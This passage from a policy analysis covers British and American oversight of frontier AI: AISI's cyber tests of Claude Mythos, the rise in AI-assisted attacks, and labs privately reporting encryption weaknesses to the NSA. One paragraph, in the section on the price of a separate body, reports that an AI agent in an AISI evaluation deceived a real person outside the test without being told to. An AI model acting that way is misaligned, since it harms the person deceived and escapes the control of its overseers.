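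Among British programs, LASR best fits the claim that commercial security work builds useful relationships. Its stated purposes include national security and "supporting commercial advantage", according to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. Companies can apply to join its network, which offers events, a newsletter and a shared workspace. Cisco is working with GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects through LASR. GCHQ's director met industry representatives at a LASR roundtable during the RSA Conference, a large security trade show. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* reports from the discussion that few organizations were buying AI security products. A small AI security firm could meet people from GCHQ through LASR, but nobody has publicly described using such a contact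 to report a severe risk.

### Testing Mythos

AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star. It published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

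Mythos failed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network and the test most relevant to power stations. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack machinery. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

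The simulated networks had no one defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones. AISI recommended regular updates, strict access controls and good logging, and referred readers to the NCSC and Cyber Essentials for help.

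Ministers did the same that week, when Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter asking businesses to follow NCSC advice and join Early Warning. Before the NCSC's conference later that month, the authorities also warned energy, water and telecoms operators about new risks, according to Politico reporting cited in iPress's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic's announcement might have prompted all this without any British tests, but officials who had their own results could at least check the company's claims.

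Commercial security work helped with a grave risk in this case, though it didn't get Britain the model. Cyber Essentials and Early Warning gave ministers something practical to recommend within days, and many firms already used them.

AISI and the NCSC also worked together on a post about using AI for defense. AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarizes the post's three suggestions, which are to use AI to harden systems, to detect and investigate attacks, and to automate parts of the response. In a separate assessment of how AI will change the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. It also expected most of the less advanced groups to adapt models that anyone can buy or download. This forecast fits the attacks of autumn 2026 well. According to the UK government's *When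 AI Leaves the Lab*, a unit that the NCSC ran with the science ministry has since drawn on AISI's test results to explore how to use frontier models to defend government networks.

In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister asked the labs to go further and develop AI for national cyber defense jointly with the government, because off-the-shelf products would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. The NCSC now has a five-year program called Cyber Shield, in which it supplies the platform and data while industry builds automated defenses. If the labs take part, the NCSC will have a direct working relationship with them that began with infrastructure defense.

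### Losing access and getting it back

In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. In October, Butcher (2026) cited a Telegraph report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, which said that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had now lifted the ban. The companies may have withheld their models simply because the White House wanted them to.

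By December 1, AISI had tested two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The models solved AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

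Three years of contact with the labs had not protected AISI from a decision in Washington, and AISI could not enforce a voluntary memorandum. The NCSC's relationships might not have offered any more protection. GCHQ has worked closely with the NSA for decades, which may have helped to reverse the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The rise in attacks

In late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some victims lost services, and others had intruders in their systems.

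The attackers exploited known kinds of flaw. Their tools searched for systems exposed to the internet, tried lists of weak passwords and misused the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's warning that such tools can take only minutes to find a weakness that had gone unnoticed for years.

On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The comparison probably overstates the increase somewhat, because it counts attacks reported to the NCSC,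 and organizations are more likely to look for and report signs of AI after a month of news about it.

Organizations in many sectors reported these attacks to the NCSC. Its everyday relationships with ordinary businesses thus gave the government early evidence of a danger to the whole country. The AI labs may have had little to add about attacks that used downloaded models. They might have been able to trace the accounts behind the illegal resellers, but no lab has publicly said that it helped the NCSC do so.

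Burnham combined this evidence with AISI's. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February it was doubling in under five months, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. It had also written to him on November 29 that AI might come to advance faster than people could oversee it, and he published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). He had already discussed the risks with Amodei and Hassabis, and planned to speak to Altman, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

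The two kinds of evidence point to different dangers. AISI measures what the best models could do, while the attackers in autumn mostly did simple things with cheaper models. A government that relied only on AISI might have worried about the next Mythos and overlooked the weak passwords, but the NCSC's incident reports alone would have given it less warning of future threats. The NCSC also makes predictions, though. In its annual review that month, it predicted repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from hostile states such as Russia and China, according to IT Pro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

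### Advice on model theft

The British arrangement has produced much less public work on model theft. The NCSC's main advice is still in the 2023 guidelines and the NSA's 2024 sheet, which the NCSC helped write. Following the sheet's advice would not stop a determined state. The NCSC evidently knows this is a problem, because it has warned that developers will almost certainly put speed ahead of security, which would benefit state-linked hackers.

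Most frontier labs are American, which may explain why Britain has left much of this work to the NSA. But Google DeepMind is based in London. Jarvis said in April that Anthropic was making room for 800 employees in Britain and that OpenAI had chosen the country for its first permanent base outside the United States. Foreign spies could approach these companies' employees in London as easily as in San Francisco.

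If GCHQ learned of such an approach, the NCSC would be well placed to warn the company, since it is part of GCHQ and already advises businesses. American officials, by contrast, have to work across CISA, the FBI and the NSA. No British warning of this kind is publicly known, but any warning would probably be secret.

### The price of a separate body

AISI makes the commercial route to model access largely unnecessary. It got access to Mythos, while CISA did not, despite its work with companies. But having a separate body isn't enough. The United States also has one, CAISI, and the White House took away much of its influence within months.

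AISI has had far more money than CAISI. The Star put AISI's government backing at £360 million, against about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The £360 million probably covers several years, which would make the annual gap smaller. Despite this funding, AISI can pay most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down offers worth millions from AI companies.

AISI is also easy to disrupt. Its move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put it closer to the prime minister, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. A month later AISI had a new director, its third in less than two years.

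Testing dangerous models carries risks that writing guidance does not. During a 2026 AISI evaluation, an AI agent deceived a real person outside the test without anyone telling it to. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had switched off some of the safeguards to see what the models could do. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic a "serious reminder" of the risks (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*, 2026).

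AISI also depends on the goodwill of companies it might need to criticize. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. An American agency can offer a lab a government contract, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take a model off the market. Britain has much less power over companies based in California, but AISI can offer them free, skilled testing and a published verdict that other people trust.

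That openness is an advantage over the newer American arrangement. Within a week, British water companies could read what Mythos had done in AISI's simulations, while the NSA's benchmark for the same kind of ability is classified. The companies still needed the NCSC's help to act on the results, because AISI does not secure networks.

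## The encryption weaknesses reported to the NSA in 2026

Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies and the NSA kept this secret for months. The disclosures are the clearest public example of AI companies warning an agency about a possible catastrophe before outsiders knew of it. The NSA soon asked a great deal of the companies in return.

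### Encryption and its replacement

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank payments, medical records and private messages, and closely related methods let a computer check that an update came from the software's maker. Much of this depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover them from the result if they are large enough. A powerful quantum computer could do it, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses different problems, which should be too hard for a quantum computer as well.

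NIST has published post-quantum standards since 2024, but organizations have been slow to adopt them. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that in March 2026 Google moved its recommended deadline for the switch to 2029, a year ahead of the usual target. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports that only 27% of companies in one survey were set to take the necessary precautions in time.

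The delay matters because spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until they can read it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a file has to stay secret until 2040 and someone learns to break its encryption in 2030, replacing the encryption in 2029 won't protect the copy a spy made in 2026.

### From the summer to December

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress toward cracking encryption. The companies believed they plausibly could do it with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The NSA was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work.

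| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | The labs and the government begin private talks |
| October | Anthropic puts its code-breaking research on hold, according to Reuters' sources |
| November | Google brings its own nearly to a standstill, according to the same sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes separate work on lattice cryptography; The Information reports a pause at OpenAI |
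| December 2 | The NSA warns the public, and eight large technology companies back the call for faster upgrades |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm in a joint statement that they found weaknesses |
| December 6 | Reuters and Axios report on the NSA's proposals and its hold over unreleased models |

All the dates before November 30 come from anonymous sources. OpenAI and Anthropic said in the joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that they would not publish exact timelines.

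A weakness can be serious long before anyone can use it. For example, 256-bit elliptic curves encrypt much of the traffic between programs on the internet, and the best publicly known attack on them takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. A machine that managed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a model found a shortcut that cut the work to 2⁹⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 39 years, and a government with 40 such machines would need about one year. Cryptographers would want to replace the curves at once, but no ordinary criminal could afford the attack.

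That shortcut is a made-up example, because the companies have not said which systems are affected or by how much. Mint's *AI exposed weaknesses in internet encryption* reports that the weaknesses are believed to affect the older systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic said that NIST's new standards rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

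The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove many encryption methods that it does not approve for those networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. But it also suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet, according to Sen in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. This is a small clue that the agency does not think the labs could soon break RSA at that size. Sen also points out that the agency did not tell operators that any of the methods on its removal list had been broken.

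### Two government statements

On December 2, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It said that these discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. ITPro reported this as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government, although the NSA had signed both statements.

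Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements were "answering different questions". One was about whether an attacker can break well-made encryption now, and the other was about data that attackers are already storing to decrypt later. He is probably right. The agencies also chose their words carefully, since a threat can be serious without being both immediate and widespread. Both statements would still have been true if a foreign state could read a few very valuable messages in 2028 at enormous cost.

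The audiences differed too. The NSA was mainly addressing the people who run military and intelligence networks, where some information must stay secret for decades. CBS News reported that the agency told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. The calmer statement was more useful for an online shop, whose customers' card numbers expire in a few years.

The strongest outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that he told the Financial Times "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but also said there was no immediate danger. He worked for neither the companies nor the US government, and his colleagues at GCHQ include many of Britain's best code-breakers. His confirmation may be less independent than it looks,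 because it is unclear whether they checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA. Still, he had no obvious reason to vouch for a finding he doubted.

Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said the NSA's warning was "not business as usual", according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agency had been pressing organizations to upgrade for some time because of the threat from quantum computers. As recently as October 1, it announced new post-quantum measures and cited only the quantum threat in its headline. By then the labs had probably been talking to the agency for weeks or months. The NSA may have planned those measures long before, but they also let it push for the right fix without revealing what it had learned.

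### The lattice papers

These private findings are separate from work that Anthropic published two days before the NSA's warning. In that work, unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. That mathematics concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, where it is hard to find the point nearest to a given position.

The private findings affect cryptography that organizations use today, while the published method targets some of the cryptography that will replace it. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from the published one, and OpenAI and Anthropic later said the two discoveries were unrelated.

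The government wants everyone to move to encryption standards of the kind Anthropic had just attacked, but the lattice attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers, found that it would need much more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical, Sabin reported. It would also require a quantum computer, according to CBS News. Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" without affecting today's security. That doesn't justify staying with the older methods, but it is a good reason to build systems whose encryption can be replaced quickly, as the NSA also recommended.

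Anthropic handled the lattice work much more openly. It showed the results to the review group and the US government, then published them so that anyone could look for mistakes. Cryptographers normally work this way. Only the findings about cryptography in current use were discussed in secret, which suggests that Anthropic and the government judged the danger of publication case by case.

### What the companies gave and what they got

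A researcher who finds a software flaw is normally expected to tell the vendor, wait for a fix and then publish. A weakness in the mathematics behind encryption has no single vendor, and fixing it means replacing the encryption in millions of products. Some equipment has encryption that cannot be changed, so the owner has to buy a new machine. The finding could therefore have to stay secret for years.

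OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They also added safeguards to stop their models, including the ones their own staff use, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, at least two years ahead of Google's recommended deadline. The most critical systems are due to finish earlier.

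The companies had their own reasons to do some of this. Both would have wanted to protect their own systems once they knew about the weaknesses, and neither would have wanted a customer to rediscover them with its product. Giving the government a say in publication was the larger concession, because the labs compete for mathematicians and a major cryptography result would have made an impressive announcement.

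In return, the companies got a warning backed by the government's authority. A bank has more reason to replace its encryption if the NSA tells it to than if a lab does, particularly if the lab won't explain why. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three companies welcomed it. The White House also promoted the joint statement and a statement by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praising the cooperation. This was a big change for Anthropic, which had spent much of the year in disputes with the administration.

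The NSA could presumably also tell the labs whether their findings were important, though no one has said that it did. It would have had to be careful, since replying "we knew that already" would reveal which weaknesses it knew about, one of its most valuable secrets.

Even a vague disclosure caused problems. Rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, and Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply as traders considered the warnings. The agencies had to say enough to make organizations act without causing a panic or telling a rival where to look. Knowing that a weakness exists helps a foreign code-breaker even without details.

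### Whether the research stopped

Accounts differ on the scope of the NSA's request. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. According to Head Topics' summary of the Financial Times, the agency wanted the companies to do such research only through tightly defined teams, which sounds more like a change in who does the work than a halt.

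The news reports differ even more on what the labs did. Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to Faisal. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all three had. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story carried by Khaleej Times, said Anthropic and OpenAI "appeared to confirm" on December 5 that they were still running encryption tests.

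AFP's evidence is weak. It quoted OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In their statement, the companies attributed that view to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, although they plainly agreed with it. They also wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but a lab could continue those tests while it paused the search for new attacks. For example, staff might test a new model by asking it to break a weakened cipher, without trying to discover anything.

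A broad pause with some exceptions seems most likely, because Reuters gave the most specific account, with a month for Google and another for Anthropic. A small team at one or more of the labs may well have continued the work with the NSA's knowledge. Neither the agency nor the companies have publicly explained the terms.

A pause would limit how much spies could steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would take the labs' work and use it to break encryption. Mathematical results are also harder to guard than model weights. A thief might need weeks to move a terabyte of weights through a restricted connection, but could write down the idea behind an attack on a few sheets of paper. According to accounts published that week, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had fully reached the security level meant to stop criminal gangs, let alone the level needed to stop a state.

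Goldwasser's objection is also strong. If Chinese labs are a few months behind American ones, they may find the same weaknesses even if American labs pause, and defenders would then know less about which systems to replace first. Whether to pause depends largely on how many weaknesses remain. If the labs have already found the main ones, more research mostly creates more secrets to protect. If there are many more, and some affect the post-quantum standards, it would be much better to find them before the whole world has switched to those standards.

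The NSA's preference for small teams is a reasonable compromise between these positions, at least for a while. Fewer people would know the results, and the research could continue. But a small team at a lab would miss errors that a larger group of outside cryptographers might catch.

### Clearances and a first look

In an exclusive on December 6, which appeared in Hindustan Times' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting rules. According to Faisal's summary, two people familiar with the matter described these proposals, which the agency had already shared with AI companies:

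- People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.
- Commercial users of AI would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. It could perhaps use the export rules it applied to Anthropic's models in June, but the NSA may have hoped the companies would agree voluntarily.

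The clearance rule would affect foreign researchers most, since few of them could get a clearance. A foreign mathematician at OpenAI might have to leave a project she started, and might not be allowed to read what a model later found with her methods. Google DeepMind could have a particular problem because it is based in London. The United States might accept British clearances, but many of DeepMind's staff are neither American nor British.

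It would also be hard to decide whom the rule covers. The labs found these weaknesses while testing general models, and a model that is good at number theory may find an attack while working on something else. Even if a lab's cryptographers worked in a secure room, an engineer without a security clearance could be the first to read the model's output.

The rule would help the labs in some ways. Employees with clearances could hear what the NSA already knows about a weakness. Security specialists had also asked that same week for the labs to receive classified briefings on foreign hackers. If the government sponsored cryptographers for clearances, some of them might later be able to attend. But the government would have granted the clearances to control the research, so they would hardly show that guidance for businesses leads to greater access.

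Letting the NSA see findings first raises the same worry as the agency's reported offensive use of Mythos. The NSA could keep a weakness secret to use it for spying and delay warning everyone else, while American companies and hospitals kept using the weak encryption.

In 2026 the NSA warned the public faster than the labs had expected, which is evidence against that fear. However, at least two companies had found weaknesses independently, which made them hard to keep secret. The NSA might act differently if a single team with security clearance reported a weakness that nobody else was likely to find for years. The labs could reduce this risk by agreeing on a publication deadline before they report a weakness, as security researchers often do with software companies.

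Limits on commercial users would have the broadest effect. Banks and software firms use AI models to check their own encryption, and university cryptographers use them to test new proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them. If only the labs and the NSA could use the best models for this testing, outsiders would have less reason to trust the next encryption standard, especially outside the United States. Attackers could use downloadable models, which the limits would not cover.

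### Models the government held back

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and said it was not entirely clear why the government kept it hidden.

This is hard to reconcile with the June executive order, which made early government access voluntary. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was still in talks with developers because it wanted "access to all the models". He did not confirm that any company had given the agency an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. If VandeHei is right, the NSA either already had more access than Kosiba acknowledged or gained a lot of influence in about three months.

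The report is plausible but gives few details. VandeHei named no models or companies, and "rejected" might mean that officials stopped a release, asked for stronger safeguards or decided against using a model themselves. Some of the cases may already be public, since "several" could include the two Anthropic models that came off the market in June because of Commerce Department controls.

A lab may also find it difficult to refuse a formally voluntary request. The labs had seen the government withdraw a competitor's products with a single letter, and some of them wanted contracts. If an NSA official had asked for another month of testing, a lab could have felt pressure to agree even if the official mentioned neither fact.

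VandeHei called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". He argued that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. He also argued that its hidden role almost certainly influenced the president's choice of Clayton to lead his AI task force. CAISI's researchers would probably dispute the point about skill. The point is fair for code-breaking, since much of the world's most advanced work in that field happens at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. It applies less well to biological weapons or deceptive behavior, which other bodies understand better.

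A lab that tells the NSA about a dangerous ability might get expert help, but it might also be unable to release its model on schedule. The three labs still reported what they had found, but they might be slower to do so next time if they conclude that their reports led to the pause and the proposed rules.

### Whether the labs would have called anyway

By the summer of 2026, the labs and the government already had many contacts. In September 2023, General Nakasone said the NSA had talked with top experts at leading American AI companies, including about what the agency thought they should watch out for, according to MeriTalk's *Nakasone*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor dated from August 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

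Anthropic's ties to the NSA had become especially close. In May 2026 US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House chief of staff had authorized the agency to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's ban. They also said that a classified contract was nearly finished. Some Anthropic employees were reportedly working at the agency, so an Anthropic researcher who found an encryption weakness could have asked a colleague whom to contact there.

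These relationships probably made it easier for the labs to report the weaknesses, but few of the relationships grew out of security guidance for businesses. The agreements with CAISI's predecessor covered testing for severe risks, and the NSA wanted to obtain the Mythos model. The best sign that an older relationship mattered is VandeHei's account that the labs told CAISI as well as the NSA. CAISI had lost much of its influence by then, so a company that cared only about power could have skipped it. But CAISI's staff were the labs' usual contacts on testing, and the labs had found the weaknesses while testing models.

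CISA, by contrast, is not known to have received the private reports, despite its playbook. It signed the joint statement on December 2, but VandeHei does not list it among the agencies that the labs approached. The labs may have told CISA too, or the NSA may have passed the information on.

A lab with no such history would very probably have called the NSA anyway. The agency is best known for code-breaking, and it sets the encryption rules for the government's most sensitive networks. The lab would also have wanted the government involved to protect itself. If the news had leaked, or a thief had used the discovery, the company would have had to explain to regulators and courts why it had told nobody. OpenAI could also have reached the agency through Nakasone, who sat on its board, though there is no evidence that he was involved.

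This case includes no lab without these ties to compare them with. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all contributed to the 2023 guidelines and had other dealings with the government. Google had a smaller part in the private talks, perhaps because it had found less, but VandeHei does not give a reason.

Earlier contacts may have mattered more after the first call. Any company can report a discovery quickly, but these labs and the NSA then kept a secret together for months, and the labs agreed to stop or restrict valuable research at the agency's request. That would have been harder without an existing relationship. However, the June export controls explain this cooperation at least as well as trust does, because the labs had seen from them what the government could do to a company it thought was being careless.

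Ordinary security work did help with the remedy. On the first day, the agencies could tell organizations what to do because NIST had published post-quantum standards two years earlier and companies such as Google had already planned their own migrations. NIST and the companies had done this work to prepare for quantum computers, and much of it was for customers who wanted their data to stay private. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting the warning on the day it came out. Between them, these companies run much of the internet's infrastructure and supply the software on most phones and laptops, so they can upgrade encryption for many people who will never read the NSA's advice.
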